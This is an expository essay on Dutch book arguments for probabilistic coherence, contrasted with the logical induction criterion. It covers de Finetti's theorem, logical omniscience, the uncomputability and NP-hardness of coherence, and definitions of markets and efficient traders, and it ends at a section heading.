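# Dutch book arguments and the logical induction criterion compared

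## How a Dutch book argument works

A Dutch book argument uses betting to argue that a person's degrees of confidence ought to obey the axioms of probability. Philosophers represent how firmly a person believes a sentence by a number from 0 to 1, called a *credence*: 1 stands for certainty that the sentence is true, 0 for certainty that it is false, and 0.5 for the attitude most people have to "this coin will land heads". The argument is that anyone whose credences break the axioms will find acceptable a set of bets that loses her money however things turn out. Such a set is called a *Dutch book*, a name from bookmakers' slang. Frank Ramsey, a philosopher at Cambridge, had the idea in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently proved the theorem behind it a few years later. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek judges that their argument is still the most famous justification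 for the thesis that credences should be probabilities.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and several co-authors adapted the betting test to a reasoner that must assign probabilities to mathematical statements before it has proved or refuted them. Their *logical induction criterion* allows some losing bets. It rules out only prices that would let an efficiently computable betting strategy win without limit while risking no more than a fixed sum. How much of the classical conclusion still holds under this milder test, and whether a reasoner who fails it is irrational, depend on the assumptions behind the classical argument.

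### A sure loss of twenty cents

For a finite set of sentences, there are three probability axioms. No credence is below 0. Every logical truth, such as "it will rain or it will not rain", has credence 1. When two sentences cannot both be true, the credence in "one or the other" is the sum of the credences in each, a rule called *finite additivity*. Credences are *coherent* if they obey all three axioms and *incoherent* otherwise.

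Suppose a ticket pays its holder $1 if a given sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A reasoner with credence 0.6 in the sentence values the ticket at $0.60. She will buy one at that price, and she will also sell one at that price, which commits her to paying the buyer $1 if the sentence is true.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow (call this sentence A) and also credence 0.6 that it will not. A bettor offers her two tickets, one that pays $1 if A is true and one that pays $1 if A is false. Each is worth $0.60 to her, so she buys both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. If both her credences were 0.4, the bettor could instead buy both tickets from her for $0.80 and collect $1. He can guarantee a profit in one of these ways unless her two credences add up to 1.

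Each purchase looks reasonable on its own, because she paid $0.60 for a ticket with a 0.6 chance of paying $1, which is worth $0.60 on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that in any Dutch book, each bet is fair by the reasoner's own probabilities, but the bets together are certain to lose money.

### The five parts

The example has five parts, and any argument of this kind needs some version of each: a rule for setting prices, a bettor, a way to settle the bets, a standard for what counts as a loss, and a premise that connects the loss to a judgment about the reasoner's beliefs.

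If a reasoner's credence in a sentence is *p*, a ticket that pays *S* dollars if the sentence is true is worth *pS* dollars to her, whether she is buying or selling. This single price is a strong assumption, and the familiar probability axioms depend on it. A more guarded reasoner might pay at most $0.40 for a $1 ticket on rain and sell one for no less than $0.60, and do the same for no rain. No bettor can make a book against her with these tickets, because the pair always pays $1, and she would pay at most $0.80 for it and demand at least $1.20 to sell it. The review *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) describes how the Dutch book theorems generalise to reasoners who state such bounds, giving a looser calculus of "imprecise" probabilities.

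They also need the *package principle*, on which a bundle of bets is worth the sum of the values of its bets. Hájek describes how money can upset both assumptions. Someone who needs a dollar for the bus home may gamble for it at odds she would otherwise refuse, and two prizes that are each too small to buy the ticket may be worth little separately but a lot together. The obvious repair is to measure the prizes by their value to the reasoner instead of in dollars. But units of value are usually defined using a theorem, going back to Ramsey, that already represents anyone with orderly preferences as having probabilities, and Hájek worries that this may make the Dutch book argument redundant. The package principle has a worse problem with infinitely many bets. Hájek reports a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Eve may eat any finite number of slices of an infinitely divided apple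 but must leave the Garden if she eats infinitely many, so each slice is worth taking but all of them together are not. The argument for the three axioms can avoid this problem because its books are finite.

The reasoner sets the prices, and the *bettor* chooses which sentences to trade, how many tickets, and on which side. This reverses the racetrack, where the bookmaker posts the odds and the customers choose. The bettor knows logic and the reasoner's prices, but he needs no private information about the weather. A bettor who knew that it would rain could take money from anyone, but his bets would make money only if it rained, so his winnings would prove nothing about the reasoner's beliefs. The bettor doesn't have to be cunning either. The reasoner would lose the same $0.20 to someone who chose the same pair of tickets by accident, so Hájek emphasizes her susceptibility to the loss. Unlike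 the logical induction criterion, the classical argument sets no limit on how long the bettor may think before he finds his bets.

A Dutch book is *synchronic* if all its bets use prices that the reasoner holds at one time, and *diachronic* if they use prices that she holds at different times. Philosophers have used diachronic books to argue for rules about how credences should change. The argument for the axioms uses only synchronic books.

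*Settlement* determines what each ticket pays. Here a ticket pays according to the truth of its sentence, and "however things turn out" means under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that logic permits. *Dutch Book Arguments* (Pettigrew 2020) illustrates the kind of principle these arguments aim to establish with the rule that nobody should be more confident that a person is taller than six feet than that the person is taller than five. Suppose a reasoner breaks this rule, with credence 0.5 in "over six feet" and 0.4 in "over five feet". The bettor sells her a $1 ticket on the first sentence for $0.50 and buys a $1 ticket on the second from her for $0.40, leaving her down $0.10. If the person is over six feet, both tickets pay, the payments cancel, and she loses $0.10. If the person is between five and six feet, she pays the bettor $1 and collects nothing, for a total loss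 of $1.10. If the person is shorter than that, neither ticket pays and she loses $0.10. She would gain $0.90 if the person were over six feet but not over five. The book works only because the first sentence entails the second, which rules this case out. The argument relies on logic to settle which cases are possible before any betting starts.

A Dutch book must make the bettor lose in every permitted case. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (2014) distinguishes this from a *weak Dutch book*, in which the bettor never gains, and loses in at least one case. A reasoner with credence 1 in rain and 0 in no rain obeys the axioms, but she will pay a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. She breaks even if it rains and loses the dollar if it does not. So coherence protects her against sure losses but not against weak Dutch books. The mathematician John Kemeny,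 in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955), identified one further axiom as exactly what Abner Shimony's stricter criterion of fairness requires. The axiom, which Kemeny himself called highly controversial, in effect allows credence 1 only for what could not have been false.

The remaining part of the argument is the *bridge premise*, which links the loss to the conclusion that the agent is irrational. It depends on the mathematics being established first.

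### A book against additivity

The rain example breaks additivity in the special case of a sentence and its negation, exactly one of which must be true. The general case takes three tickets. Suppose the Reds and the Blues are two of several clubs in a league that only one club can win. A reasoner has credence 0.3 in "the Reds will win", 0.3 in "the Blues will win", and 0.5 in "the Reds or the Blues will win", but additivity requires the last to be 0.6. The bettor sells her the two separate tickets for $0.30 each and buys the combined ticket from her for $0.50. She has paid $0.60 and received $0.50.

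| Winner | Her two tickets pay her | She pays on the combined ticket | Her result, with the $0.10 already lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reds | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| Blues | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| Another club | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

After that, the match result can't change her position, because the tickets she bought and the ticket she issued always pay the same amount. If her credence in the combined sentence had been 0.7, the bettor would have reversed every trade and she would again have lost $0.10. For tickets with a $1 prize, the loss is always the gap between her credence in the combined sentence and the sum of her other two credences.

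The arguments for the remaining axioms need only one ticket each. A reasoner with credence 0.9 in "it will rain or it will not rain" will accept $0.90 for a ticket that is certain to cost her $1. With a credence of −0.1, she would pay somebody $0.10 to take a ticket from her, and might also owe a dollar on it. Economists call this general pattern arbitrage, a riskless profit from inconsistent prices.

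### The theorem and its converse

Each of these recipes handles a violation of one axiom. De Finetti found a method that covers all Dutch books at once and also shows which prices are safe. The blog post *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) presents it geometrically.

Take a finite list of *n* sentences. The reasoner's prices for them make a list of *n* numbers, *c*. Each permitted case makes a list too, *w*, with a 1 for every true sentence and a 0 for every false one. A book is a third list, *S*, which records how many tickets she buys on each sentence, with a minus sign where she sells. In case *w* her tickets bring in *S·w* and she has paid *S·c* for them, where the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". Her net result is therefore *S·(w − c)*, and *S* is a Dutch book if this number is negative for every *w*. The theorem is then:

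Prices *c* allow no Dutch book exactly when *c* is a weighted average of the possible truth assignments *w*, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

To prove one direction, suppose *c* is such an average. Averaging her net results over all the cases with the same weights gives *S·(c − c)*, which is 0. Numbers that average to 0 cannot all be negative, so no *S* is a Dutch book.

For the other direction, suppose *c* is not a weighted average of the truth assignments. These averages form a flat-sided shape with the truth assignments at its corners, and *c* lies outside it. Let *c\** be the point of the shape nearest to *c*, and let the bettor choose the book *S = c − c\**. Because *c\** is the nearest point, no corner *w* lies further in the direction of *S* than *c\** does, so *S·(w − c\*) ≤ 0* for every *w*. The agent's payoff *S·(w − c)* equals *S·(w − c\*) − S·S*, so she loses at least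 *S·S* in every case. This is the squared distance from *c* to the shape, which is positive because *c* lies outside.

In the rain example, the corners are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the shape is the line segment between them. The point on the segment nearest her prices, (0.6, 0.6), is (0.5, 0.5), so the bettor sells her a tenth of a ticket on each sentence. She loses $0.02 whether or not it rains. With whole tickets, she loses the $0.20 from before.

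Weighted averages of truth assignments are probabilities. Each weight is the agent's credence in one complete way things could be, and the price of a sentence is the total weight of the cases in which it is true. If the list of sentences includes the negations and disjunctions of its members, prices obey the probability axioms exactly when they have this form. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates*, explains how the possible cases correspond to the most specific events that the sentences can describe. For *n* tosses of a coin there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> of these events, which is more than a million for twenty tosses.

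*Betting on Quantum Objects* (2017) uses a more general version of the result, which Kühr and Mundici proved in 2007. In this version, many sets of valuations can replace the ordinary truth assignments, and there can be infinitely many sentences. The safe, or coherent, prices are then the weighted averages of the valuations and the limits of those averages, so which prices are coherent depends on the set of valuations.

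The *converse Dutch book theorem* is the half of the theorem on which coherent prices are safe from a Dutch book. Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved it independently in 1955. Kemeny combined both halves, showing that the probability axioms are necessary and sufficient conditions for fair betting rates. Lehman acknowledged in *On confirmation and rational betting* (1955) that his first theorem was essentially in de Finetti's work already.

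The argument also needs the converse, that coherent reasoners are not open to Dutch books. If they were, the threat of a Dutch book would give nobody a reason to make her credences coherent. Hájek compares the argument without the converse to a warning that anyone who breaks a certain rule will eventually die. The warning is true, but it is no reason to keep the rule, because people who keep it die too.

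*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* states a stronger converse, that coherent credences also avoid weak books, but this is false as stated. The reasoner with credence 1 in rain is a counterexample, because her prices lie at a corner of the shape, where a bettor can make a trade that might win and cannot lose. The axioms and the list of permitted cases must also use the same logic. If the axioms require credence 1 only for the truths of propositional logic, a reasoner can satisfy them and still put less than 1 on "if *b* has property *F*, then something has property *F*", which gives a bettor a guaranteed profit. This example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

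### What Ramsey and de Finetti claimed

Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931, mentions the Dutch book only in passing, and scholars still disagree about what he meant to prove with it. In a line that Hájek quotes, Ramsey comes closer to the converse theorem, claiming that if a person's credences obey the laws of probability, the odds she will accept on different sentences fit together well enough to "prevent a book being made against you". The essay also derives probability from preferences, using the representation theorem that raises a problem for the pricing rule. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of the essay and treated the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

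In a 1931 paper, de Finetti called a person's evaluation of probabilities coherent if no competitor could guarantee himself a gain by betting against her, whatever stakes he placed on whichever of the events she had considered. From this definition he derived the classical probability calculus, including additivity, and he described all its results as "nothing else but consequences" of it (Mundici's translation). By 1937 he was identifying credences with betting rates. Anyone who accepts that identification needs no further argument to connect a person's beliefs to her prices, because the two are the same by definition.

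The two agreed that incoherence is a kind of inconsistency, like holding contradictory beliefs, and not merely bad luck with money.

### From a loss to a charge of irrationality

Nothing in the mathematics mentions rationality. Hájek lays out the argument in steps that make this plain:

1. A reasoner's credences match her betting prices.
2. If her prices violate the probability axioms, there is a Dutch book at those prices.
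3. If there is such a book, she is susceptible to losing money to a bettor, come what may.
4. If she is susceptible in this way, she is irrational.

It follows that credences which violate the axioms are irrational, and a full statement adds the converse theorem as a further premise. Philosophers have used different versions of Step 4, the bridge premise. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* uses a norm of practical rationality, on which a person is irrational if she makes decisions that are sure to lose her money when she could have avoided making them. On this reading, the fault is a sort of imprudence. Hájek distinguishes this from the conclusion that defenders of the axioms presumably want, which is that the credences are faulty *as beliefs*, whatever their financial consequences.

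Catonini and Lanzani, in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, describe the literal reading as out of favour. On the interpretation they call currently accepted, no bookmaker has to exist, and the book only reveals an irrationality the agent has anyway. In the rain example, that irrationality could be that she values the same thing at two prices. A ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain together guarantee a dollar, and she would pay $1.20 for the pair but only $1 for a dollar in cash.

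Critics have attacked every form of the bridge premise, starting with the objection that an incoherent person can decline to bet. Its defenders share a view of where the fault lies. Hájek describes it as internal to the reasoner's credences and says she could in principle detect it by reasoning alone. He has in mind an ideal of rationality suited to a logically omniscient agent, and he does not offer it as a standard for human beings.

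## Why the classical argument demands logical omniscience

Hájek's ideal of rationality suits a *logically omniscient* agent, one who is certain of every logical consequence of what she believes. The classical argument needs that ideal because coherence requires credence 1 in every logical truth, however long its shortest proof. A reasoner who doubts even one logical truth is open to a Dutch book.

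### A sure loss on a digit of π

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A computer program can find the digit almost at once, but a person who has not run it does not know the digit. Suppose such a person prices the claim at 0.1, which seems sensible because there are ten possible digits and she has no reason to favour any of them, and then meets a bettor who has run the program.

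If the digit is a 7, he buys a ticket from her for $0.10 and collects $1, a profit of $0.90. If it is any other digit, he sells her a ticket for $0.10 and never pays out, a profit of $0.10. He knows which deal to offer before he trades.

Unlike tomorrow's weather, the digit is the same in every case that logic and arithmetic permit, so the bettor's single ticket is a Dutch book. In terms of de Finetti's theorem, the sentence has the same truth value in every permitted case, so the set of safe prices shrinks to one point, either 0 or 1.

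The reasoner still loses money even though the probability axioms mention only logical truths and the digits of π belong to arithmetic. A short list of axioms about whole numbers is enough to prove the value of any digit of π, so one of these two sentences is a theorem of pure logic: "if those axioms hold, the digit is a 7" and "if those axioms hold, the digit is not a 7". She prices the first at 0.1 and the second at 0.9. The bettor buys a ticket on whichever is the theorem and collects $1, so he again makes $0.90 or $0.10.

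Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Their own version uses the previous section's rule that nobody should be more confident of a sentence than of something it entails. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" entails "the digit is a 7", in the sense that no permitted case makes the first true and the second false. A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

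The philosopher Ellery Eells wrote in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) that the bettor needs only enough logic and mathematics to spot the incoherence and work out the bets.

The classical argument requires only that an agent be open to a sure loss, whether or not any bookmaker knows enough to exploit her. Suppose a distant digit of π is not a 7. Oddly, an agent who assigns probability 0 to its being a 7 without a moment's thought is safe from a sure loss on that claim, while an agent who assigns 0.1 is not. Yet Garrabrant and colleagues list assigning about 0.1 as a mark of good reasoning when someone has no efficient way to predict the digit, an idea they trace to Leonard Savage's 1967 work.

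Defenders of the classical argument can reply that coherence is an ideal, and that falling short of it over a digit of π is forgivable, but Daniel Garber thought this reply concedes too little. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), he argued that the standard account excuses ignorance of facts but condemns ignorance of logic, and he could see no reason for the difference. He wrote that not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing the number of volumes in the Library of Congress.

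### No program can price arithmetic coherently

No machine could reach the ideal of coherence about arithmetic, so people's failure to reach it is not due only to human limitations.

If Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent, then coherent prices for its sentences must give 1 to every sentence the axioms prove and 0 to every sentence they refute. The prices are computable if some program can take any sentence and any margin of error and return a number within that margin of the sentence's price.

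Suppose there were such a program. A second program, called a *separator*, could use it to compute each sentence's price to within 0.1, then answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. A provable sentence would get a result of at least 0.9 and a refutable sentence at most 0.1. The separator would therefore always stop, answering "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one. Its answers to the remaining sentences do not matter.

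No separator exists. Given one, a programmer could write a program *P* that works as follows:

1. *P* writes out the sentence "*P* stops and prints 0". It can do this because, by a theorem of Stephen Kleene, a program can always obtain a copy of its own code.
2. *P* runs the separator on that sentence.
3. If the separator answers "yes", *P* prints 1. If it answers "no", *P* prints 0.

If the answer is "yes", *P* prints 1. Peano arithmetic can prove this by tracing the finite run, so it refutes the sentence, and the separator should have answered "no". If the answer is "no", *P* prints 0. Peano arithmetic then proves the sentence, and the separator should have answered "yes". The separator is wrong in both cases, so no separator exists, and no program can compute coherent prices.

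This proof does not use additivity. No computer can put 1 on everything provable and 0 on everything refutable, even if it sets its other prices at random.

Logicians have known since about 1950 that no program separates the provable sentences from the refutable ones. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show by another route, which does use additivity, that the prices cannot be computable. They go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, choosing one that has positive probability together with everything accepted so far. At least one of the two must, because their joint probabilities with the accepted sentences add up to the probability of those sentences, which is positive. If the prices were computable, a program could find such a choice at each step by calculating the probabilities more and more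 precisely until one was confirmed to be positive. The program would then list a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

The attempt to compute coherent prices fails only narrowly, because some coherent prices are *limit computable*, meaning that for each sentence a procedure produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the price. The simplest method adds sentences to the axioms one at a time, leaving out any that contradict what is already there, then gives 1 to every sentence in the resulting collection and 0 to the rest. No program can always tell whether a contradiction will turn up later, so the guesses may have to change. Averaging several such collections gives prices between 0 and 1.

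Mercier and colleagues do not think limit-computable prices are good enough, because they come with no guarantee about how fast they converge. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but they have guarantees about how fast their estimates improve. The complaint matters for logical induction too, since Garrabrant and colleagues say that the properties of their algorithm hold either in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to hold.

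The result depends on how the bets settle. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework settles every arithmetical sentence by whether it is true of the ordinary whole numbers. Coherent prices must then be 1 for every arithmetical truth and 0 for every falsehood, including sentences that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute. Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, so no arithmetical formula could define these prices. If bets instead settle by what the axioms prove, an undecidable sentence can have a price strictly between 0 and 1.

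The 2026 paper makes the old difficulty more precise but does not resolve it. Mercier and colleagues end by looking for a middle ground, a computable probability function that learns logical facts over time, and suggest allowing "impossible worlds" in which inconsistent sentences are true together. They do not discuss logical induction, which gives up coherence on any particular day so that its prices are computable.

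### Finite lists are hard too

Restricting the reasoner to a finite list of sentences built from "and", "or" and "not" removes the computability problem. A program can write out every assignment of true and false and check whether the prices are a weighted average of them. But the number of assignments doubles with each new basic sentence.

There is probably no shortcut that always works. In 1988 George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether such a list of prices is coherent is *NP-complete*. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but a fast general method for finding them would yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that no one has found a fast way to solve. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

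Both halves of this result follow from the geometry of the previous section. Coherence is quick to check given the right evidence because, if the prices for *n* sentences are a weighted average of truth assignments, some *n* + 1 of those assignments are enough to produce it. Anyone who has those assignments and their weights can verify the prices with a little arithmetic. The problem is hard because a price of 1 on a single complicated sentence is coherent exactly when at least one assignment makes the sentence true, and finding out whether one does is the original NP-complete problem. Itamar Pitowsky showed in 1991 that the problem remains hard when the list contains only basic sentences and conjunctions of two of them.

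The bettor has the same difficulty. Even if he is given a promising set of bets, he must check that it loses the reasoner money in every permitted case, and no known method does this quickly for every set. The classical argument can ignore the time this takes only because it gives him unlimited time to think.

### Letting the reasoner's ignorance count

De Finetti's theorem suggests a possible repair, which is to allow more cases so that more prices are safe from a Dutch book. If the 87,653rd digit of π is 7 in one allowed case and a different digit in another, a bet that it is 7 pays 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A price of 0.1 lies between these payoffs, so a bookmaker can no longer guarantee a profit against it. At most one of these cases is logically possible, so anyone who repairs the argument this way must specify which impossible cases to allow, and for whom.

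Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that a reasoner's own knowledge should determine what counts as possible for them. On Eells's account, Hacking restates the probability axioms in terms of possibility. A sentence has credence 1 if its negation is not possible, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. He then replaces logical possibility with *personal possibility*, where a sentence is personally possible for someone who does not know that it is false. A person need not know the consequences of what they know. They may know *p*, "if *p* then *q*", and the rule that leads from these to *q*, but still not know *q* because they have never put them together.

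Hacking adjusts the betting argument by requiring that the bettor know no more than the reasoner about either logic or facts. The bettor then cannot guarantee a profit from her price of 0.1 on the digit until she works out the answer.

Eells objects that these axioms are far too weak. If the bettor knows no more than the agent, he can find a Dutch book against her only when she could have found it herself. She therefore passes the test as long as she does not know she is incoherent, so the axioms require less of her the less she thinks. For example, she could price bets on rain and on no rain at 0.6 each and still pass if it had not occurred to her that the two exclude each other.

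Good wanted credences to evolve as the reasoner thinks. Garber discusses this as the *evolving probability* model, and he takes it to treat coherence as a goal of inquiry that the reasoner need not meet at any given moment. He objects that the model gives too little guidance along the way. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.5 in a hypothesis and 0.3 in the hypothesis together with some evidence, and then discovers that the hypothesis entails the evidence. Coherence now requires the two credences to be equal. She could lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.5, or raise both to 0.6, and the model favours none of these. So it does not determine whether her discovery supports the hypothesis.

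Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that his new field equations explained it. The anomaly supported Einstein's theory, but it already had credence 1, and learning what one already knows cannot change any credence. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this as an objection to the probabilistic account of evidence. Garber's answer is that Einstein instead learned that his theory entailed the anomaly. A logically omniscient Einstein would have known this as soon as he thought of the theory, so the answer works only if people can have credences below 1 in true logical claims.

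To make room for uncertainty about entailments, Garber narrows the language to sentences that concern the reasoner's present problem, rather than every sentence that science might need. These are some hypotheses, some evidence, and sentences of the form "this hypothesis entails that evidence". Garber treats each sentence as atomic, with no internal structure, and allows every assignment of true and false to them. Coherence then puts no constraint on her credence in any single entailment. He adds one rule so that "entails" keeps some of its meaning. Her credence in "*A*, and *B*, and *A* entails *B*" must equal her credence in "*A*, and *A* entails *B*". If she becomes certain of *A* and of the entailment, she must then be certain of *B*. Garber shows that she can still have intermediate credences in entailments under this rule.

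This makes the price of 0.1 coherent, since "the digit is a 7" can be one of the labels. But it also permits prices that guarantee a loss. Suppose the reasoner has ten labels, one for each value the digit could have, and prices each at 0.9. The ten tickets cost her $9 and pay $1 in total, yet her prices pass Garber's test because one of his permitted cases makes all ten sentences true. Garber could add by hand the fact that no two of the sentences can both be true, but then whoever sets up the problem decides which logical facts count.

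Garber's test is also too strict. Eells points out that it demands certainty of every truth built from the labels with "and", "or" and "not", including some too complicated for anyone to recognise, while allowing doubt about "everything that is *F* is *F*", which is a single label. It can even require certainty of one sentence but not of another with exactly the same form, because a label hides the second sentence's structure. In Garber's defence, he describes the method as a pocket calculator for particular problems, and a problem with a handful of hypotheses will not contain many very complicated tautologies, but the formal version has infinitely many sentences.

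Eells thinks the line should follow complexity, so that a reasoner is at fault for missing easy logical facts but not for missing hard ones. He also considers letting rationality come in degrees, depending on where her line falls, but leaves others to develop such a measure. Logical induction tries to fill this gap by limiting how much computation the bettor may use.

### Cohering with the contradictions found so far

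A more recent proposal replaces the reasoner's knowledge with the record of a computer search. A theorem prover runs for a while and records which sets of sentences it has found contradictory. The reasoner's prices must then satisfy the axioms relative to that record. A sentence has price 1 if the search has found its negation contradictory, and the prices of two sentences must add up to the price of their disjunction if the search has found that the two conflict. This condition is called *relative coherence*. It is stricter than Hacking's version, because the reasoner's prices must respect what the search has found even if she has not thought about it.

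However, the rules use only contradictions that involve one or two sentences, so they can miss conflicts among three or more. Consider the claims that a digit is "1 or 2", "2 or 3" and "1 or 3". Any two can be true together, but not all three. Suppose that the search has found only this three-way conflict, and the reasoner prices each claim at 0.9. She satisfies the rules, but a bettor who has read the same record can sell her all three tickets for $2.70, knowing that they will pay at most $2, so she loses at least $0.70. The proposer suspected that the rules fit the record poorly, and left open whether they are enough to protect her from such losses. This example shows that they are not enough. He also had no proof that prices satisfying all his conditions exist.

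The proposer of relative coherence also wanted a rule for changing prices as the search goes on. When the search produces a new result, the reasoner should adopt the credences she previously had on the supposition of that result. The betting argument for this rule involves bets on the results themselves, and it requires a bettor who can learn things about the search that the reasoner has not learned. The proposer admits that his only justifications for this assumption are that the argument needs it and that the resulting requirement still seems possible to meet. Relative coherence began with a bettor as ignorant as the reasoner, and this assumption gives the bettor back some of the advantage.

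### Bets that never settle

A bet on the digit of π can be settled, since anyone with a computer can find the digit. The classical argument assumes that bets on every sentence can be settled, but a mathematical conjecture may never be proved or refuted. The usual axioms of set theory, for example, are known neither to prove nor to refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. A ticket that pays on proof from those axioms will therefore never pay, whether it is on the hypothesis or its negation.

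Suppose a ticket pays $1 once someone proves its sentence, and nothing otherwise. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the sentence "the conjecture is true or it is not". This sentence has an immediate proof in classical logic, so its ticket's price should be $1.

If the reasoner prices the conjecture and its negation at 0.6 each, the classical Dutch book still works. The bettor sells her a ticket on each for a total of $1.20 and buys a ticket on their disjunction from her for $1. She pays out $1 on the disjunction and can collect at most $1 from the other two tickets, so she loses $0.20 if someone settles the conjecture and $1.20 if nobody does.

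Now suppose her prices are too low, 0.5 for the conjecture and 0.2 for its negation. The bettor reverses the trades, buying those two tickets for $0.70 and selling her the disjunction for $1. The disjunction pays her $1 immediately, which puts her $0.70 ahead. If someone settles the conjecture, she pays the bettor $1 and ends with a loss of $0.30. If nobody ever does, she keeps the $0.70, so her loss is not certain and there is no Dutch book.

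Additivity therefore weakens to an inequality. The prices of two sentences that cannot both be true must add up to no more than the price of their disjunction. In the example, the missing 0.3 can represent her credence that the question will stay open. A reasoner may still choose additive prices, since they satisfy the inequality, but she doesn't need them to avoid a Dutch book.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson argues for keeping additivity and changing the logic. In intuitionistic logic, proving a disjunction requires proving one of its parts, so "the conjecture is true or it is not" is not a logical truth, and a ticket on it pays only when one of the other two tickets does. The reasoner can then price the disjunction at 0.7, the sum of 0.5 and 0.2, and the bettor gains nothing by trading in either direction. Weatherson gives a Dutch book argument for credences of this kind, but it assumes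 a reasoner who knows every truth of intuitionistic logic. It therefore handles unsettled bets but still demands logical omniscience. The Dutch book on the digit of π still works against the reasoner, because a finite calculation proves or refutes the claim in either logic.

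## The logical induction criterion as a test against limited bettors

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a betting test that a reasoner could pass while still unsure of a distant digit of π. They kept the bettor of the classical argument but made it a computer program with limited running time. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues refer to Dutch book arguments with "computable bookies". The usual summary of the criterion, found for instance in *Math for AI safety* (2026), is that it rules out unbounded profit at bounded risk. The exact definitions differ slightly from this summary, especially the definition of profit.

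### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

A *market* is an endless series of price lists, one for each day, computed by a single program. The list for day *n* gives every sentence φ a price P<sub>*n*</sub>(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1. As in the classical argument, the reasoner will buy or sell a $1 ticket on the sentence at that price, and the price is her credence. Garrabrant and colleagues picture her filling in a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day.

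Most people know that 1+1 is even, but they have to count to know whether a long sum of ones is even. The classical Dutch book argument treats a reasoner as if she had already counted. In a market, her beliefs are only what she has written down, so they include the answer from the day she enters it.

While the reasoner works, a *deductive process* publishes theorems. It is a program that produces a finite set of sentences D<sub>*n*</sub> for each day *n*, and each day's set contains the one before. It could represent mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database. In the standard example, D<sub>*n*</sub> contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner can read these theorems, but she is supposed to give them high prices long before their proofs appear.

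A *plausible world* on day *n* assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every published theorem in D<sub>*n*</sub> true. It need not respect any other logic, so an equation such as "1+1=2", or a claim that begins "for every number", counts as a single unit. Until the deductive process publishes "1+1=2", some plausible worlds make it false.

Garber also treated sentences as units, but let whoever set up the problem choose which logical facts counted. In logical induction, the deductive process determines which facts count, and it keeps adding more. Until it proves the value of the 87,653rd digit of π, the digit is 7 in some plausible worlds and not in others; afterward, only worlds with the correct digit remain plausible.

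### Efficient traders

A *trader* is a rule that produces an order for each day. For each sentence it trades, the order contains a formula for the number of tickets to buy, where a negative number means a sale. The formula may use any prices up to and including that day's. It can add and multiply them, take the larger of two numbers, and divide in a way that rules out division by zero. These formulas vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't make the order jump.

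Suppose that the reasoner prices φ at $0.30 and "not not φ" at $0.50. One of the traders that Garrabrant and colleagues describe buys the cheaper ticket and sells the more expensive one, trading a quantity equal to the price gap. Here it buys 0.2 of a ticket on φ for $0.06 and sells 0.2 of a ticket on "not not φ" for $0.10. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the payments cancel and the trader keeps $0.04. This is the same book that de Finetti's nearest-point method gives, at twice the size. Both books shrink to nothing as the prices approach safe ones.

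The order also records the money spent or received. In another example from the paper, a trader buys four tickets on "1+1=2" at $0.90, sells three on "1+1≠2" at $0.05, and sells one on Goldbach's conjecture at $0.98. It spends $3.60 and receives $1.13, a net cost of $2.47. At the reasoner's prices the trade is worth nothing, like each bet in a Dutch book. Its worth in a plausible world depends on what is true there. If the deductive process has published nothing about these sentences, the trader loses $6.47 in the worst plausible world, where 1+1=2 is false and Goldbach's conjecture is true. It gains $1.53 in the best, where 1+1=2 is true and the conjecture is false. Once the process publishes "1+1=2", the trader gains at least $0.53, even if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

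A trader is *efficiently computable* if some program writes its order for day *n* in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The limit covers only writing the order, so a trader may bet on the output of a program that would take longer than the age of the universe to run, as long as it can write down the sentence and the number of tickets quickly. Garrabrant and colleagues say the choice of polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. A smaller class of traders would give an easier test, which a faster but less capable reasoner could pass.

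### What it means to exploit the prices

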